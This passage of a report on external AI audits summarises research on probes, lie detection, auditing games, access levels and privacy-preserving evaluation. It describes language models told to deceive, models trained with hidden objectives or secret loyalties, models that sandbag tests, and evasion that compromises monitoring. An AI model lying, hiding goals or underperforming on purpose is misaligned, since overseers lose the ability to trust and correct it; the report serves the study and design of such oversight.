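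- model access, from the final answer alone to raw scores or word probabilities, and then to the hidden layers, beginning with the one nearest the output
- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts
- computing power, which they measured by the size of the probe

They trained a probe for each combination, repeated this 64 times with different random draws, and tested the probes on new cases. Then they looked for combinations that worked equally well. If a probe with little access and a lot of data does as well as one with more access and less data, an auditor can trade one resource for the other in that task.

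### Estimating a fairness gap

The fairness test used 1,650 small classifiers, programs that each make a yes-or-no decision from five numbers. One number marks which of two groups a person belongs to. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups' rates of "yes" decisions, whereas New York's impact ratio divides one rate by the other. The probe estimated the gap using between 4 and 100 queries, and Goyal and colleagues measured its average error.

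Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the amount of data. Access to the classifier's internal values reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Sampling error helps explain this. If an auditor estimates each group's rate from *k* queries, the standard error of the gap between two groups is at most √(0.25/k + 0.25/k). That bound is 0.50 with two queries per group, 0.10 with 50, and 0.01 with 5,000. Access to the model's hidden layers gives more detail about each decision but doesn't enlarge the sample. For this task, an auditor would therefore lose little if a company refused to open its model but offered more queries instead.

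### Detecting substituted answers

A company could cheat in such an audit by returning the result for a different input from the one the auditor submitted. For example, if the auditor asks about a woman whom the software would reject, the company could return the result for a similar man whom it would accept. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they chose a similar input that produced the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The probe had to tell the real results from the substituted ones.

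The experiments measured success with the AUC, as in the sepsis studies. When the probe received only the yes-or-no decisions, its AUC stayed at about 0.50 however much data it had. This is no better than guessing, because a plausible "yes" contains no information about the input that produced it.

On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped, up to about 100 per classifier, but only when the probe had access to more than the decision.

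The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the company cheats. In a variant of the test, Goyal and colleagues chose the nearest input with the opposite decision without matching its confidence, and the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection. A more determined company could invent the internal values too. The researchers expect that faking many layers consistently would be hard, but they tested only real values taken from the wrong input.

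### Detecting lies

The third test used four language models with downloadable weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The transcripts came from an existing dataset in which a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

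This table gives the average AUC across the four models, using the largest probes.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

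A probe with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts reached an AUC of 0.92, higher than the 0.90 reached by a probe with access to no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. After the first layer, more data could replace further access. One layer with 1,000 transcripts gave an AUC of 0.974, about the same as six layers with 300 transcripts (0.971). Computing power mattered little. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger improved the AUC by at most 0.035.

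The averages combine very different results for each model. For Mistral, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities (0.856) were slightly better than 100 transcripts with a hidden layer (0.849). For Gemma, it took 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities to match 100 with a hidden layer. For Qwen, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave only 0.88, compared with 0.98 for 100 with a hidden layer. A regulator that based an access rule on tests of Qwen would require more access than an auditor of Mistral needs.

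The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training, such as denying knowledge of the answer to a dangerous question or deliberately picking the wrong option. With the most data and full access, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the wrong-option test, the probes for Llama and Mistral were no better than guessing. Extra training data made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse on new lies, on average. The probes may have learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor who reported the 0.99 would overstate how well the method catches unfamiliar lies.

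### What the simulations leave out

Goyal and colleagues' results show which resources helped their probes, but another method might achieve more with the same resources. The classifiers in the first two tests were tiny and used artificial data. All the tests trained the probe on labelled examples, such as replies already marked as lies. An auditor who suspects a company's unreleased model of lying would first have to find or create such examples.

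The experiments also did not test the value of a model's weights, its training data, internal documents or operating logs. These matter more than hidden layers for many of the questions in earlier cases. For example, even with full access to Cruise's driving software, the California DMV could not have learned from it that staff knew about the dragging.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) used interviews and documents to assess a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They found problems specific to each system. But they didn't repeat the assessment with fewer records, so it's unclear from the study how much each document contributed.

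### The 2025 auditing game

A contest among human teams is closer to a real audit. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a language model that they had trained to pursue a hidden objective and asked the teams to identify it. Three succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query it through an interface did not.

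The game shows that auditors can find a hidden objective when they have enough material, but it is weak evidence that access made the difference. Even if access had been irrelevant, there was a one-in-four chance that the one failing team would be the team with the least access. The teams may also have differed in skill. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which of them mattered. *AI Deception* (2025) lists training data analysis as a separate auditing technique from black-box and white-box methods.

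The game also had no harmless models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team tried to identify those two. The auditors classified only one model correctly, and they wrongly accused all three harmless ones. After they were allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly. With so few models, two out of five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

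Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing the problem than at identifying which models had it.

To get a larger sample, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour per audit, and succeeded if any was right.

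| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that adjusts internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Other white-box tools helped with some of the models, but none did as well overall as the best black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence and still not help, because the agent used the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't form a hypothesis from it. A more capable auditor might have made better use of the same access. None of the tool sets included the training data, so the study doesn't contradict the 2025 game. It shows that access to a model's internals may help little if the auditor can't interpret them.

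### Levels of access for outside evaluators

Two proposals from January 2026 would give evaluators and companies a standard way to describe what they have agreed on. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the one before it, and relate them to different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
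|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, and versions without safety training | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Word probabilities, and training on the evaluator's own examples | Settings and tools in use, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All internal values, and full control over further training | Make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

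They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when, for example, the decision to release a model depends on the results. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies. In 2025, some outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, so even the 20 days in AL1 would have given them considerably more time.

Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access don't appear to substitute for one another. For instance, an evaluator without white-box access may miss a hidden trigger in a model's behaviour, even with the full training data. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, data sometimes replaced access, but "data" there meant more queries to the model, not documents about it, so the two findings don't seem to conflict. Charnock and colleagues also accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation,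 because word probabilities give a more precise result from fewer queries.

The lie-detection results suggest expanding AL2, which includes word probabilities but doesn't list hidden layers. A single hidden layer gave most of the improvement, so a company could let evaluators read one layer without giving them everything in AL3.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They cover the whole company as well as its models.

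| Level | Typical work | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Differences between documents and actual practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some internal values, records of decisions, and interviews across the company | Careless practice and selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs, and problems outside the sample |
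| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on hardware, and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. At AAL-3, the audited company would no longer be allowed to pay the auditor. The proposal described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible in January 2026.

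It also recommends that if a company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial audit standards allow. Otherwise, the company could improve its result by hiding damaging evidence.

The labels don't replace a list of what the auditor received. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes the model's raw scores for possible next words in its lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues put the closely related word probabilities in their middle level. METR's autumn work at Anthropic doesn't fit either scale neatly, because it included the internal data and interviews of a moderate-assurance audit but no testing of the unreleased models.

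Both scales draw on existing practice and expert judgement, not on measured detection rates. Nobody has shown how many more problems an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit. Researchers could measure this by planting known faults in a company's records and models, then sending in separate teams with different levels of access.

### Why companies resist

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes what companies want to protect. A model's weights cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Details of the model's design and training could help competitors. The training data may include users' private posts or videos, which privacy law can prevent a company from sharing. Descriptions of safeguards could help people get around them.

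Even limited access carries some of these risks. Researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a model's internal design and extracted training data through ordinary queries. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Companies have given similar reasons for redacting evidence from outside reviews.

Some reasons for secrecy are harder to justify. Bucknall and colleagues note that a company might keep its training data private to avoid copyright claims, or hide the exact version of a model so that it can submit a cautious version for evaluation and sell a different one.

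Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If they send the questions through a company's interface, the company can record them and train its next model on them. That model would then score well on those questions without having become safer or more capable. Questions that test for dangerous knowledge may also be harmful if leaked.

### Secure rooms and private computation

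The simplest protection is a restricted interface, which keeps the model on the company's servers and gives the evaluator only the agreed values, such as those from one hidden layer. An evaluator can read documents in a secure room or on a monitored company laptop. Businesses use similar "clean rooms" before mergers, often with a separate team that sees the confidential files but stays out of decisions where having seen them could create a conflict of interest.

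A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. The company loads its encrypted model and the evaluator loads encrypted test questions. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the score. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

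A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. The company first publishes a digital fingerprint of its model, then proves for each query that the model with that fingerprint produced the answer. A company that substituted the answer to another question couldn't produce a valid proof, so the auditor could catch the cheating in Goyal and colleagues' second test without seeing any hidden layers. Such proofs still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

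| Method | What it protects | What it can't protect or prove |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted interface | Weights, against direct copying | Design details that the outputs reveal; the evaluator's questions |
| Secure room | Documents, against copying | What the evaluator remembers; the evaluator's work, if the company is watching |
| Secure enclave | Both the model and the test questions | Secrets that the results reveal; whether customers use the same model |
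| Zero-knowledge proof | The model or data behind a calculation | Whether the calculation was the right one, or the data complete |

An auditor who may ask only for totals from a company's user records can still learn about individual users, even if neither side intends it. For example, if 40 of 500 users discussed a medical condition, and 39 of the 499 users other than Anna did, then Anna discussed it. To prevent this, the system has to refuse such pairs of questions or add small random errors to the totals, which makes the audit slightly less precise.

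These methods protect the information a company provides but can't reveal what it has left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes looking for secret training runs through compute accounting, in which the auditor compares a company's total use of computing power with the activities it has disclosed. If the company's chips ran for 10 million hours and the disclosed work accounts for 8.5 million, the auditor can ask about the other 1.5 million without first seeing any model. The hours have to come from a record the company can't easily alter, such as a tamper-resistant log on the chips.
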